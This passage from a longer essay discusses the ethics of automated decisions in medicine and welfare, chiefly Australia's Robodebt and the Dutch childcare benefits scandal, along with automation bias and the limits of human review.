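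This is a persuasive defence of the patient who uses Nolla. She did not understand why her dermatologist chose one cream over another either, and if the AI's results are as good, she benefits as much as before. The defence is weaker for the doctor, because patients can usually stop checking only because the doctor has learned to check. If the doctor also follows the AI's recommendation without checking it, nobody involved in the patient's care may know why the treatment is right for her. Ferreira replies that a process can deserve trust without an expert to scrutinise it, and that results are the only available test. But by the time results reveal a fault, some patients have already had the wrong treatment.

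Ferreira's argument is also strongest when a patient would otherwise get no treatment. An AI that nobody fully understands may be a clear gain for that patient, and Utah's officials cite a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. Someone who could see a good dermatologist next week already has access to care based on understanding, so the AI has to offer her something more, such as a lower price.

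### What a patient can claim from her doctor

Suppose two patients receive the same acne cream on the same day, one from a dermatologist and the other from software. Both get the same true explanation and the same help if the cream irritates their skin. It is hard to find anything that the software's patient lacks. Nobody has judged or condemned her, as a criminal court would, and she isn't owed the satisfaction that a dermatologist gets from using their training.

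A seriously ill patient whose treatment has stopped working may need a person who understands what dying means to sit with her and talk about what to do. A doctor can give her that attention and compassion even if software made the prognosis. A patient can also claim honesty. If she chose a specialist for his judgement and he only confirms what a program recommends, she isn't getting what she believed she was, but he can remedy that by telling her.

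The strongest reason for patients to have doctors who think for themselves is that they may need those doctors to argue for them. When a Californian insurer refuses a treatment, the patient's doctor gets a direct phone number for the clinician responsible. The call is useful only if the doctor can explain why the patient needs the treatment. A doctor who recommended it because a program did, and who has lost the skill to judge independently, will have little to add when the insurer's clinician disagrees.

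## Welfare benefits: automated debt and fraud decisions

Like insurers, welfare agencies can refuse people money, but they can also demand back money people have already spent. Australia and the Netherlands both used software to look for people they had overpaid. Australia removed officials from much of the process and the Netherlands kept them involved, but both governments wrongly pursued large numbers of people.

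### How averaging created debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia ran a debt recovery programme that became known as Robodebt. People on benefits there report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had income figures for longer periods, usually a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread a person's taxed income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher and the person did not explain why, the government claimed a debt.

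Suppose a woman works in a shop for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight. She then loses the job, truthfully reports no income, and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of 13 fortnights at work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
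| Income in each of 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Income for the year | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefits | $600 | $200 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

The yearly total is correct, but it doesn't show when she earned the money. She owes nothing but gets a bill for $5,200. Students were also likely to get incorrect bills because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

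The woman would need her old payslips to show that she did not owe the money. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) notes that many people could not produce theirs, so in practice they could not contest the debt. Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives a higher count of 526,000 people, with 794,000 false debts. The government promised refunds and paid a further $112 million in a 2021 settlement. In June 2026, Beach approved another settlement of up to $548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). This settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after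 a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

### Who could have stopped Robodebt

In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed.

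The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by four others, including Morrison. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial.

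Outside bodies also failed to stop the scheme. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging when people appealed, but the government kept using it on everyone else. It stopped only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful and a case reached the Federal Court.

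The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the agency carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. Roughly 81 percent of the reviews therefore took place after ministers should have stepped in.

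### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance. In 2013 it began using a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why a score was high. Investigations also began without the model, as when fraud teams targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them.

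Officials then applied the rules very harshly. Suppose a parent receives €10,000 towards childcare that costs €11,000 and must pay the remaining €1,000, but can prove that she paid only €900. A proportionate rule would have her repay about €100. The tax office would demand all €10,000, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law. The tax office also refused many parents a repayment plan because it considered them fraudsters.

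The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

Here too, people inside and outside the government had warned of problems. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of one group of parents, and a lawyer inside the tax office advised it to compensate them. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament, which had passed the harsh law, and the courts, which had upheld it. The cabinet resigned the following month.

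### Did it help to have people involved?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". There is good evidence for this. Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 cases a year, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer who saw the shop worker's file could have asked when she lost her job. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that once the government removed the officers' checks, the agency could process as many cases in a week as it previously had in a year. The Royal Commission found no meaningful human intervention in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the scheme's online phase.

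But the online phase covered only about a fifth of the reviews. Staff were more involved in later phases, according to BTW Media, and the government still claimed unlawful debts. An officer told to average the woman's income would send her the same $5,200 bill.

In the Netherlands, officials read the files, wrote the letters and rejected the objections. They had time to notice that a parent was missing proof of only €100, but the rule made the amount irrelevant and their office expected fraud. Their involvement protected parents very little because they didn't have the reasons for the score or the authority to make an exception.

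These two cases can't show how much human involvement helps in general. The countries had different laws, and both schemes are famous because they failed, while benefits systems that pay people correctly don't lead to inquiries. But the cases do show that having a human in the process isn't enough to prevent this kind of injustice.

Many of the Dutch officials probably weren't exercising judgement, so a defender of human decisions could argue that theirs weren't truly human. But if every bad decision by a person is excluded this way, requiring human decisions just means requiring good ones, which supporters of algorithmic decisions also want.

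### Why people are poor monitors

Automation bias is the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice too readily. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) warns that officials may approve a system's output because they lack the time, context or skill to do anything else. They may also follow it to reduce their responsibility, as bail judges seem to do.

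In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why more careful staff would not solve the problem. Even highly motivated people cannot stay alert for rare faults beyond about half an hour. They also lose skills they no longer use, as may happen to doctors who rely on AI. If an agency uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it makes little sense to ask a person to judge whether each decision is acceptable.

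Later research on aviation, shipping and driving suggests that the most dangerous systems are reliable enough that people stop checking them carefully, but still make errors that matter. Suppose a system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 300 wrong. An official who checks them finds mistakes all day and stays alert. If the system gets ten wrong, she can approve everything and be right 99 percent of the time, and she will probably miss most of the ten. If it gets one wrong in a million, her inattention hardly matters. When an agency cuts its software's errors from 300 to ten, human review may therefore catch a much smaller share of those that remain.

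It helps to give officials their own part of the decision. For example, software could match the tax and benefit records, and an official could talk to the claimant about why they differ. She would then be investigating the case rather than just monitoring the software. An agency could also add known errors to her caseload to test whether she notices them.

By 2017, lawyers, tribunals and the people receiving the bills had all pointed out the flaw in Robodebt, so inattention cannot be the main explanation for it. The officials who might have acted on the flaw lacked the power or the will. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems, which would help more than training them to pay attention.

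Reviewers with real power create a different problem, because they can make a system's decisions worse as well as correct them, as bail judges can when they overrule risk scores. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) considers an employment service that uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers get training. Politicians choose the algorithm to serve social goals, such as reducing unemployment among women, and caseworkers make the final decisions. Caseworkers may not know or share those goals. In a simulation on a standard dataset, caseworkers who could change only a limited number of recommendations still had a large effect on whether the service met the goals.

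In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight required, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Officials can point to the reviewer when someone questions the system, and blame the reviewer when it fails. Article 22 gives agencies a further reason to add a reviewer, since its ban covers only "solely automated" decisions. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

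This is a strong case against relying on reviewers as the main safeguard, but a weaker one against including them among several. A reviewer who catches a third of the errors still helps the people affected by those errors, provided the agency doesn't use her presence to excuse the errors she misses.

### The argument from power

The objections so far concern bad results. Republican philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome, offer one that would apply even to an accurate system. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes freedom as being able to choose according to one's own wishes, with the protection of the law, whatever others want. A slave whose master happens to be lenient is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Applied to benefits, the argument runs roughly as follows:

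1. A person is unfree to the extent that someone else has unchecked power over her choices.
2. An agency that can stop her income or take money from her bank account has great power over her choices.
3. If she cannot find out how it decides, challenge the result or help to change the rules, that power is unchecked.
4. So she is unfree even if the agency has always paid her correctly.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that this idea of freedom plays in theories of what the state owes its citizens. One doubt is whether a person who always gets the right payment loses much from a power that nobody misuses. The argument from freedom is more persuasive than usual in welfare, because people on low incomes have to plan around the possibility that the power will be misused. A mother who knows that the agency could demand €10,000 next year may not dare to accept a few extra hours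 of childcare.

However, the argument does not show that a human should make the decision. Software has no wishes that a claimant could be subject to, so the power over her belongs to the ministers and officials who chose the rule and can change it. Automation can even make her freer, because a program that applies a public rule gives a clerk who dislikes her less room to act on that dislike. The Dutch parents depended on officials who could treat them as fraudsters, and they were no less dependent because those officials were human.

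Robodebt's automation removed the clerk's discretion, but it let a few senior officials impose an unlawful rule on hundreds of thousands of people at once. If a thousand clerks had been told to apply the rule, some might have refused or leaked the instructions. Publishing the rule and allowing a body outside the department to suspend it would have reduced the senior officials' power.

Most of this is compatible with the outcome account. Raz counts independence among the conditions of autonomy, so for him being at the mercy of a government agency is a bad outcome even if the agency makes no mistake. On the agency account, citizens should also be able to hold somebody responsible. Investigators did name the people responsible for Robodebt, so automation did not make this impossible, but it took years and an inquiry that could compel documents. In 2021 the Federal Court had seen little evidence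 that ministers or officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and the Royal Commission later uncovered thousands more documents.

### Does the state owe people empathy?

The Australian government has promised to raise and recover debts "with empathy and respect". The Royal Commission recommended more face-to-face help and more social workers, and said that people on benefits had often been made to feel ashamed and isolated. Empathy here means understanding how a situation looks and feels to the person in it. Today's software may imitate that understanding but is not known to have it.

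Someone who receives a false debt notice while grieving or ill may need to hear a person say that it will be sorted out. Many of those who wrote to the Federal Court described shame at being branded "welfare cheats", and a refund doesn't remove that. These are good reasons to have staff whom people can reach, but weaker reasons to have those staff calculate the debt, because a social worker can talk sympathetically with them whether a person or a computer calculated it.

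Human administration can be unkind too. In December 2016 a minister, Alan Tudge, went on television and told people with benefit debts that the government would track them down and that they might end up in prison.

The state also can't guarantee that an official will feel empathy, but it can guarantee some of what an empathetic official would do, such as giving people time to reply, assuming that a small mistake is honest, and not taking rent money to recover a debt. A Dutch rule that reduced the benefit only by the amount parents couldn't prove would have spared them more than kind officials applying the old rule could. Rules don't foresee every case, so someone must still be able to make exceptions for hardship. Such exceptions matter more for benefits than for most loans, because people on benefits usually have no other provider.

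### A person, or a way to stop the system?

Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) mostly recommends changes to the system. It says people should have a clear route to review and be told plainly that a machine is involved, and that debts should not be collected while people dispute them unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommends that independent experts be able to inspect the rules and that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions.

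Carney tests Australia's reforms by imagining a future scheme identical to Robodebt except that it is lawful. Someone who appealed could probably get her own debt corrected, but that would not necessarily correct anyone else's. She also might not know that a machine had made the decision, because the disclosure rules remain inadequate. Robodebt ended on legal grounds, so a scheme that was lawful but wrong could last much longer.

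The results of individual appeals should therefore affect whether an agency can keep using the system. A law could, for example, require an agency to suspend a method once tribunals had rejected it in five cases, until a court ruled on it. Some suspensions would be unnecessary, but they would only delay the state's income, whereas a month of automated errors at 20,000 cases a week would affect more than 80,000 people. Australia has since shown that a pause is possible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines automated cancellations of jobseekers' payments that may have been unlawful, and notes that one kind of cancellation, which involved 45 people, stopped in September 2024.

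Robodebt and the Dutch scheme were wrong on the outcome account because they took money and security from people who had done little or nothing wrong, and on the agency account because nobody properly considered those people before accusing them. People who hold either account would also want notice, appeals, repayment and a way to stop the system. They disagree about whether software should decide alone once those are in place and the calculation is right. Suppose employers reported wages every fortnight, so that software could compare actual income with what people had declared. Someone who holds the outcome account would let the software issue debts, but Engin and colleagues would still require a human to take part in each decision, at least where it used the state's coercive power.

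That requirement would be expensive. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, officers would have needed 57 years for Robodebt's 1.15 million reviews. The government would have to hire far more officers or leave many real overpayments uncollected. But the loss would fall mainly on the public budget, so a moderate anthropocentric view is easier to defend here than for bail or transplants, where the loss would fall on people in jail or waiting for a liver.

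The question is easier still if debts are separated from accusations of fraud. Working out what someone owes after an honest mistake is mostly arithmetic. Calling someone a fraudster condemns them, so the arguments for a human judge in criminal cases also apply, though with less force because the person does not face prison. An agency could let software calculate overpayments but require a named official to hear the person's explanation before making any finding of dishonesty. The Dutch officials would have met the requirement for a named official, but often they had not heard the person's explanation.
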